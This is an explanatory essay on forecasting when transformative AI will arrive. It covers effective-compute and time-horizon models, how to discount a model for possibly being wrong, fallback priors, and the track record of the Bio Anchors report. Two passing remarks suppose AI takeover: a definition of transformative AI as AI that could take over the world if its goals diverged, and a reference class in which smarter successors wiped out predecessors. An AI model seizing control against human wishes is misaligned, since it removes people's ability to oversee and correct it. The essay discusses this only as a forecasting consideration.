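# How far to trust short AI timelines, and what could delay transformative AI for decades

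## What timeline models predict and how they can be wrong

A timeline model is a calculation that turns assumptions about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) into probabilities for when AI will pass some milestone. Forecasters enter quantities such as the growth of computing power and the yearly improvement in algorithms, and the model gives the probability of reaching the milestone by 2030, 2040 or another date. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that such models shape expectations in research, industry and government, although the field still lacks forecasts with known outcomes to check them against.

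Forecast dates have moved much earlier in five years. In 2021, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The two forecasts concern different events, so they are not directly comparable. The second comes from an "aggressive" model, which here means one that puts most of its probability on the next few years.

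### What counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Karnofsky, who defined it this way in 2016. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines it more concretely as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if its goals diverged from ours.

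Neither version is precise enough to pin to an exact year, so most people forecast a more specific milestone. One common milestone is AI that can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Another is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Surveys of AI researchers have asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when labour will be fully automated.

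How a question is framed can strongly affect the forecast. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to framing, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either date.

A new AI capability will first exist, probably inside the company that built it, before it is used in ordinary products and has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be shorter. Most timeline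 models cover only the first stage, and often only the automation of AI research. They predict when a precursor of transformative AI will arrive, and the time from that precursor to transformative AI needs a separate estimate.

### Reading a forecast

A forecast of this kind is a spread of probability over years. Suppose that at the end of 2026 an imaginary forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of transformative AI:

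| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 10% | 40% |
| 2030–2031 | 10% | 50% |
| 2032–2035 | 15% | 65% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 80% |
| 2046–2065 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2065, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, but this forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by the end of that year. The median, the date with even odds on either side, is the end of 2031. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 (the 10th percentile) to the end of 2065 (the 90th).

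Real forecasts look much like this. Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines. It peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030 and a 90th percentile beyond 2050. Ord objects that almost any listener would take "four years", the time to that median, to mean three to five years.

The median is nearly useless for judging the chance of a long delay. If the imaginary forecaster moved 15 of the 20 percentage points that lie after 2045 into the years 2032 to 2045, the mode and median would not change, but the chance of a wait beyond 2045 would drop from 20% to 5%. The probability on dates decades away is called the long tail, and it is usually judged by the 90th percentile.

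Probability distributions for when transformative AI will arrive are nearly always skewed to the right, with a peak in the early years and a long, thin tail. This is partly because transformative AI cannot arrive before today but has no latest possible date. Changes in the pace of progress also have uneven effects. If a milestone is four years away at the current pace, doubling the pace brings it two years closer, while halving the pace delays it by four. A model author at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adds that computing power and the human workforce will probably grow more slowly further out, so the probability that doesn't fall in the early years is spread over many later ones.

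### From computing power to a date

Most current timeline models start with compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI. Compute alone understates progress because developers also learn to get better results from the same amount of compute. Researchers therefore multiply compute by the gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a new method needs only a tenth of the computation to reach the same performance, and the developer also triples its computation, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

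The efficiency part is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is loose, since better training data probably accounts for much of the fall. Epoch AI's older *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computation needed halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly three times a year. The more recent Epoch essay's best guess is about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty.

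To get a date from effective compute, a modeller also needs a measure of what AI can do with it. The best known is the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks that ranged from picking out a script file by its name (three seconds) to speeding up a trading simulator (eight hours). They then gave the same tasks to AI systems and fitted a curve of each system's success rate against human time. The time horizon is the point where that curve crosses 50%, which was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

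The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long the AI can work. An AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in far less time. METR, the nonprofit behind the measure, stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do anyone's day job, because the tasks are mostly software work with automatic scoring and the human times come from people new to the project.

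A small model by Thomas Kwa shows how the pieces connect. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa multiplies compute C by algorithmic efficiency S to get effective compute, and converts that into f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate:

f = σ(v × (log CS − log E))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation follows capability. A second equation describes how automation feeds back into effective compute. As AI takes over tasks, human researchers move to the remaining ones, algorithms improve faster, and effective compute therefore rises faster. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, which weakens this feedback.

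A rough version of the calculation can be done by hand. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. The midpoint, 37.5%, means 0.6 automatable tasks for every one that still needs a person. At 99% automation, the ratio is 99 to one. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, each 17-fold rise in effective compute multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, so going from 0.6 to 99 takes roughly five such rises. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and each 17-fold rise takes a little over 13 months. At that rate, automation reaches 99% in less than six years, in the second half of 2031. The full calculation, which lets growth rates change along the way, has a median in 2032.

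Unlike that chain, the much larger AI Futures Model includes time horizon. It starts with a guess at the horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers, then calculates when there would be enough effective compute to reach that horizon.

### Wrong numbers, wrong structure, missing factors

A model can be wrong because its inputs are wrong. The envelope calculation gives the start of 2029 if v is at the fast end of Kwa's range, and the middle of 2034 if v is at the slow end. Some input errors matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of 2.3 times shifts a forecast by about five months. An error in the growth rate matters more because it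 compounds.

If a timeline model's equations have the wrong structure, measuring its inputs better will not fix it. For example, plotting time horizons on a scale of doublings suggests that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relation was close to linear on that scale, which gives some support to extrapolating from today's longer horizons.

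Effective compute has a similar weakness because it multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency as if the two were separate trends. Epoch AI points to evidence that some algorithmic gains grow with the scale of training. If so, a slowdown in spending on chips would also slow algorithmic progress, and a model that extrapolates each trend separately would not predict this.

The distinction between a model's parameters and its structure is not always clear. In the AI Futures Model, a single parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, so it determines the shape of the curve. METR reports that changing this parameter could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. An Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.

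Timeline models can also be wrong because of what they leave out. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their model doesn't account for training data separately. It implicitly lets data improve in proportion to algorithms, which Lifland suspects makes its dates somewhat too early. It also omits the automation of chip design and production, which would speed up the later stages. Their forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so estimating a real-world date requires allowing separately for regulation or a deliberate pause.

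The spread of dates that a model reports usually covers only parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers when the structure is taken as given. Kwa, for example, drew each input at random from a plausible range, ran the calculation many times, and collected the dates. Every run uses the same equations and has the same omissions, so extra runs can't expose a fault in either. Meta-uncertainty is the remaining doubt about whether the model itself is sound. Halstead allowed for it by judgement, cutting the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The second cut roughly doubles the probability of a date after January 2035.

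Allowing for the possibility that a timeline model is wrong can also make early arrival more likely. *Views on when AGI comes*, whose median is around 2075, gives human-level AI a 3% to 10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years, and says the figure would be lower without an allowance for model uncertainty. By the same reasoning, anyone whose model puts arrival far away should move some probability closer. Recent forecasting errors give some support for this adjustment. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all underestimated the pace of progress.

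### What is already settled, and what could still cause a delay

Several old reasons to expect a long wait for transformative AI no longer hold, including the claim that AI cannot do original mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It also credited the model with helping to solve long-open problems in mathematics. Recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Kwa and West's 2025 extrapolation had placed month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but at the present pace they would come in mid-2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI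 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Models are still weak at judging which research is worth doing, which may remain a reason to expect a long wait. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

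Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. A delay of decades, meaning that transformative AI arrives after about 2045, would take a large and lasting obstacle, and there are three main candidates. First, algorithmic progress could slow, or a necessary idea could go undiscovered, leaving effective compute to grow little faster than the supply of chips. Second, some essential tasks could lack a workable training environment. Reinforcement learning improves a model by grading its repeated attempts, which is hard to do when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Third, investment could collapse or stall because of tighter credit, a public backlash or disappointing results, causing another "AI winter" like those in which research went dormant before.

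## The formal argument for discounting a model

Halstead's allowance for model error was a matter of judgement. Probability theory can make such a judgement explicit. The best-known statement of how to do this comes from a paper about whether physics experiments might destroy the world. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when an expert calculates the probability of an event, the result is the probability assuming the calculation is sound. It makes no allowance for the possibility that the expert relied on a false theory, left something out or made an arithmetic mistake.

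### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, which is the figure the expert calculated. P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, P(not A) is the chance that it isn't, and P(X|not A) is the probability of X in that case. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so the disagreements are about which numbers to put into it.

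Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw and, if it is flawed, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. Multiplying these gives one in a million. The reader's probability is about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The chance of a serious flaw may even be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get.

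The blogger Scott Alexander gave a simpler illustration in a 2010 essay, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. In his example, a statistical model gives the incumbent in an election a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and the reader knows nothing else about the race. Alexander would be much less confident, because far more than one election model in a billion is wrong. The incumbent is almost certain to win if the model is right, so the chance of losing comes mainly from the chance that the model is wrong.

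Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists estimated that the chance of it creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, over a million times the estimated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, which the experts had missed. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through billions of years of natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe an Earth that hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so the mistake did no harm.

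For the newer Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues used the formula to calculate how small the unknown terms would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then P(X|not A) × P(not A) must stay below about 15 in 100 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had offered a reason to put it that low. They concluded only that the safety report should not be the last word, not that the collider was dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) later raised the same objection to a physicist's talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

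The correction can be tiny for moderate probabilities. If an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, a calculated 10% might become 10.001%. But the correction matters for AI forecasts, because nobody should be 99.9% sure that a timeline model is sound, and a large P(not A) changes even moderate probabilities. The correction can also multiply small probabilities, such as the chance of a long delay. A model that leaves 5% for all the years after 2035 is therefore open to much the same correction as the collider report.

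### Theory, model and calculation

A model can be wrong even if its parameters are right. An astronomer calculating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth can try many values for its position, speed and mass, but this won't show whether the calculation leaves out a planet or uses the wrong theory of gravity.

Ord and colleagues therefore split the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its theory (T), the adequacy of the model built on that theory (M), and the correctness of the calculation (C):

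P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which heat flows out of the Earth, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the rock. Better temperature readings would only have narrowed the range around a wrong answer. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a failed model. Its designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15.

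In a timeline forecast, the theory might be that AI abilities follow from effective compute. The model is the set of equations that links effective compute to a milestone, and the calculation is the code. To use invented figures, a forecaster might give the theory an 85% chance of being good enough, the model 85% and the calculation 97%. Multiplying these gives 70% for the whole, so three fairly confident judgements can still leave substantial doubt.

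"Adequate" is the right test because every timeline model is wrong somewhere. A model whose dates are off by six months is still adequate for someone asking about delays of decades. P(not A) should cover only errors so large that the dates no longer mean much. Anyone who counts every known imperfection will trust the model far too little.

Agreement between two models adds confidence only if they would fail for different reasons. If each has an independent 30% chance of being worthless, there is a 9% chance that both are. But most current timeline models extrapolate effective compute, so one flaw in that approach could make them all worthless, and the chance that two of them fail together is closer to 30% than to 9%.

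### A worked example

For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 might have an aggressive model that gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2029, 70% by the end of 2030 and 95% by the end of 2035. We can assume the model spreads the remaining 5% evenly over 2036 to 2045, and that the forecaster has 70% trust in the model.

The forecaster also needs a fallback distribution, meaning the probabilities to use if the model turns out to be worthless. Here it is a constant 3% chance each year that transformative AI arrives in that year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of getting through the four years from 2027 to 2030 without it is 0.97⁴, or about 89%, which leaves 11% for arrival. The combined chance by the end of 2030 is therefore 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 11%, or 52%. The same steps give the other rows:

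| By the end of | Model | Fallback | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 50% | 9% | 38% |
| 2030 | 70% | 11% | 52% |
| 2035 | 95% | 24% | 74% |
| 2045 | 100% | 44% | 83% |

The median moves by less than a year, from the end of 2029 in the model alone to late 2030 in the combined forecast. The 90th percentile moves much further, from the end of 2034 to the start of 2063. All of the model's probability falls by 2045, so only the fallback contributes to later dates. The combined forecast therefore reaches its 90th percentile when 0.3 × 0.97ⁿ drops to 0.1, where n is the number of years after the end of 2026. That takes 36 years.

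The forecaster's trust in the model should also change as time passes. Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030. That outcome had a 30% chance under the model and an 89% chance under the fallback, so it counts against the model. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the outcome's probability under that distribution, which gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the model and 0.3 × 0.89 ≈ 0.27 for the fallback. The model's share of the total is 0.21 ÷ 0.48, so trust in it drops from 70% to 44%.

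This has a large effect on the forecast. At that point the model alone would still give an 83% chance of arrival within five years. Mixing it with the fallback at the new weights lowers the chance to 45%, whereas keeping the old weights would give 63%. With the new weights, the median moves to 2038, nearly eight years later than it was before the four years of waiting.

In practice, everyone would take into account how AI had progressed, not just the fact that transformative AI hadn't arrived. The model would deserve more than 44% credence if AI had reached every milestone on schedule except the last, and less if progress had stalled in 2027.

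Other starting levels of trust, with the same model and fallback, give these results:

| Trust in the model | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of arrival after 2045 | Trust if nothing arrives by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | End of 2029 | End of 2034 | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | Early 2030 | 2039 | 6% | 75% |
| 70% | Late 2030 | 2063 | 17% | 44% |
| 50% | Mid-2033 | 2079 | 28% | 25% |
| 30% | Late 2038 | 2090 | 39% | 13% |

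Modest doubt about the model barely changes the median. But once the weight on the fallback is well above 10%, the 90th percentile depends almost entirely on the fallback.

### Where the fallback comes from

The 90th percentile therefore depends heavily on the choice of 3% a year. With trust still at 70%, a fallback of 1% a year would put it in 2136, and a fallback of 10% a year would put it in 2039. The median would stay in 2030 either way.

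The most careful attempt to derive such a number is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has used, and that it hasn't produced AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI in the coming years.

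Davidson started with a rule that Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + 2). With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance for the next year is 1 in 66, and it falls slightly with each further failure. The total chance over the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%.

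Davidson thinks this is much too high, because with N = 0 the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, and nobody in 1956 should have thought it that likely. The semi-informative method replaces the 50% with a figure based on loosely similar cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Starting from 1 in 300, the yearly chance after 64 failures is still about 1 in 364, and the total chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

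So the long record of failure is weak evidence against AGI soon, because 64 years without success are about what one would expect if the yearly chance was small to begin with. In this framework, putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% mostly requires having believed in 1956 that it would take hundreds or thousands of years to develop.

The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in researcher effort, the central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8%. If a trial is a similar increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems, the estimate is 15%, because computation was growing fast enough to fit many trials into a few years. Davidson combined these versions, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and reached 8% by 2036, though plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%. Karnofsky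 treats the result as a guide to the burden of proof, not as a forecast. In his view, transformative AI soon shouldn't be too surprising, since the history of AI is short and investment is growing fast.

By this standard, a fallback of 3% a year is high. Davidson's 8% over 16 years comes to about half a percent a year, and even Laplace's rule, carried forward to the end of 2026, gives only 1.4% for the following year. With Davidson's central estimate as the fallback and 70% trust in the model, the 90th percentile would lie beyond 2100. But Davidson deliberately left out everything AI has learned to do, so that a forecaster could add it afterwards. A forecaster who gives up on a particular timeline model still knows what AI can already do, so a fallback somewhat above Davidson's range seems reasonable, though no calculation shows that 3% is better than 2% or 5%.

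Some people reject the method outright. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI, let alone give it a probability. Davidson defends the method by saying that nobody has to believe in the trials. He considers them a convenient way to produce a range of smooth distributions over how much time, labour or computation AGI will require, and says other ways would give similar results.

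The choice of comparison cases is a more serious weakness. A single event belongs to many classes, each with its own rate, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to use. Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) illustrates this with two classes for the danger from AI. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But in all of about a dozen cases where a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, the newcomer wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100%. Online forecasters call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk) proposed dropping the term because people used it for so many kinds of reasoning that it had become easy to abuse.

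Other people's forecasts are an alternative source. Ord, a co-author of the 2008 paper, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason for a broad distribution, and that averaging the forecasts of three experts who disagree is a reasonable approach. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Using forecasts this way means choosing experts instead of a reference class. It is also a less independent check than it appears if the experts formed their views by looking at the same timeline models.

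### When a wrong model means earlier arrival

In the worked example, doubt pushed every date later because the fallback's dates were later than the model's. Suppose another forecaster has a model that gives only a 5% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035, and also trusts it at 70%. With the same fallback, the combined chance is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 24%, or about 11%, roughly double the model's estimate. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for error raises very low probabilities and lowers very high ones.

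Ignoring it leads to what Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine". People commit this fallacy about timelines when they find a fault in a forecast of early AI and conclude that AI is far off. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander describes critics who reasoned this way about a 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. A flawed model could be wrong in either direction, so a critic who argues for a later date has to give a reason for it.

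Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked a more sophisticated version of the mistake. In the essay's dialogue, a character named Humbali argues that anyone who might be wrong should be less confident, and so should spread probability more evenly over the years, which moves the median later. Yudkowsky replies that this argument proves too much. Humans went at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so a forecaster who claimed to know nothing else could put the median another 50,000 years away. That distribution is extremely spread out, yet anyone who adopts it is making the very bold claim that AGI almost certainly won't arrive in the next thousand years.

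The reply undermines the idea of a neutral state of ignorance, because spreading probability evenly over years gives a different answer from spreading it evenly over multiples of the time already elapsed. The mixture argument still holds against this reply, since someone who states a fallback openly and gives reasons for it isn't pretending that it is neutral. Yudkowsky also makes a correction that Humbali would like, moving dates "a little further out" because events have tended to take longer than expected, but this correction rests on observed mistakes in a known direction.

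Yudkowsky also gives a separate reason to expect errors on the late side. Most models follow a single route to transformative AI, such as scaling up today's methods. Researchers are looking for the cheapest and fastest route, and if the modelled one would take thirty years, they have thirty years to find a better one. Transformative AI arrives by whichever route is fastest, so it can't arrive later than the date for any one route. As Alexander summarised the argument, timelines would be shorter than the 2020 forecast either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone invented a replacement first. In 2026 Alexander judged that the replacement hadn't appeared, but that deep learning had succeeded quickly enough to make the overall reasoning right.

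This argument counts much more against long timelines than short ones. If a model of one route gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2050, and an independent route has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, the chance that neither has succeeded by then is 0.5 × 0.98²⁴, or 31%. The extra route therefore raises the chance of arrival from 50% to 69%. The aggressive model gives a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and three years of the same extra route raise that only to 53%. For an aggressive model, the other routes matter mainly after the modelled one has failed, which is a reason to choose a higher fallback rate and so a shorter tail.

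Conversely, a model that tracks one achievement will be too early if transformative AI needs several separate ones, because it arrives only when the last of them does. Davidson tried versions in which AGI requires meeting several goals. These versions made success less likely in the first decades of AI research but gave similar results for 2036, because they left open how many of the goals researchers had already met.

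Still, an aggressive model has more room to be too early than too late. One that predicts arrival in three years can be too late by at most three years, but it can be too early by fifty. Suppose we split the 30% of distrust in the worked example, giving 10 points to a scenario in which progress is faster than the model predicts and transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029, and 20 points to the 3% fallback. The median moves back to early 2030, almost where the model had it, but the 90th percentile is still in 2049, fifteen years later than the model's. Allowing for faster progress can therefore cancel the effect of doubt on the median, but it can only shorten the long tail, not remove it.

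### Counting the same doubt twice

Anyone who applies the formula to a finished forecast risks discounting it for something its author has already allowed for. For example, a modeller who worries that algorithmic progress might collapse can include very slow progress among the values the model samples, so the output already includes late dates. A forecaster who then trusts the model only 70% because progress might collapse is counting the same worry twice.

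In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character who stands for the author asks Humbali whether having a range around the median doesn't already admit that one might be wrong. It does, but only for the errors that the range covers. Ord and colleagues observe that an argument can include a safeguard against a mistake in one of its parts, such as a second way to reach the same conclusion, but that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed, so some doubt always has to come from outside the argument.

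A forecaster can avoid double counting by listing the reasons for distrust and striking out those the model already represents. Suppose that 20 of the forecaster's 30 percentage points of distrust concerned a slowdown in algorithms, but a fifth of the model's runs already include one. That leaves 10 points, so trust should rise from 70% to 90%, which moves the 90th percentile from 2063 to 2039, as the table of weights shows. The long tail can therefore depend more on whether the modeller widened the input ranges than on any single input.

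Doubts about the forecaster's 70% trust in a model, and doubts about those doubts, don't create an infinite regress, because the formula needs only the average level of trust. A forecaster who finds 50% and 90% equally plausible should use 70%. The 2008 paper also allows for error in its own argument. Even with a 90% chance that the argument was wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimated probability of catastrophe would rise a hundredfold, from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

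### Which probability to report

Forecasters disagree about whether to publish the model's figure or the adjusted one. *What's this probability you're reporting?* argues against the common practice of giving a probability "according to my model" when it differs from what the speaker believes. A deterministic model has no probabilities to report, and the probabilities in a model that includes chance describe randomness in the world, such as unpredictable shocks to an economy, rather than the modeller's doubts. A weighted average of several models is close to an overall opinion, since someone has to choose the weights. But a person's all-things-considered probability has a clear meaning, because it is the figure they should use to bet or to plan.

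A commenter there suggested that a model's probability can have a clear meaning too, as the probability of the event if the model is correct, which is P(X|A) in the formula. This interpretation suits timeline models fairly well, although some judgement also goes into the models themselves, for example in Kwa's choice of input ranges.

The all-things-considered forecast is the one to act on. Forecasters do allow in it for the possibility that their whole picture is wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander attributes part of a 25% chance of AGI after 2045 to the possibility of being "fundamentally wrong about everything". But if only the adjusted figure is published, readers may adjust it again. In the worked example, the model's 70% by the end of 2030 became 52%. A reader who mistook the 52% for raw model output, and discounted it with the same trust and fallback, would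 arrive at 40%. Publishing the model's figure together with the trust and the fallback prevents this, and lets readers replace any one of the three they disagree with.

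## The track record of earlier forecasts

The 70% trust in the model in the worked example was an assumption. One way to choose such a figure is to look at how earlier forecasts turned out. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score their main predictions, but enough time has passed to check their inputs and their milestones for the years up to 2026.

### The Bio Anchors report

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, was probably the most influential forecast of its time. In it, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated when a developer could afford the computation to train a transformative AI. Alexander thinks the date she gave was about twenty years too late.

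Cotra first had to estimate how much computation that would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. The main ones start from the human brain and use this formula:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the computation the AI performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the AI made it better or worse. N is the number of trials of such changes that training needs, and it rises with the size of the AI.

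Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), ten times the central estimate for a brain, and gave the AI about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable parameters. With a horizon of 30 seconds and roughly one trial per parameter, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. The horizon was Cotra's biggest uncertainty, since anything from a second to several years seemed plausible. The report therefore has short, medium and long versions of this anchor, along with three others:

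| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale AI, up to 17 minutes per trial | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale AI with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale AI, 17 minutes to 12 days per trial | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
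| Long horizon | Brain-scale AI, 12 days to 32 years per trial | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low. She also ruled out amounts of compute that developers had already used, because if those had been enough, a company would have built transformative AI by then.

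The second half of the calculation was about how much computation developers could afford. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP. Together, these assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

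A rough calculation shows where the date came from. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor is 300 billion times higher. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would close that gap in 29 years, which gives 2049. The full model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

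Cotra's announcement of the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, describes these figures as "very much in flux", and the report includes a conservative and an aggressive version alongside the main one. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the main one and 45% in the aggressive one.

### An error in one growth rate

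Effective compute has actually grown about 10.7-fold a year, according to the comparison in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective. Raw compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. (Alexander writes there that forecasters had expected 3.6-fold growth, but that is the measured figure for raw compute. They had expected about 2.5-fold for the two combined.)

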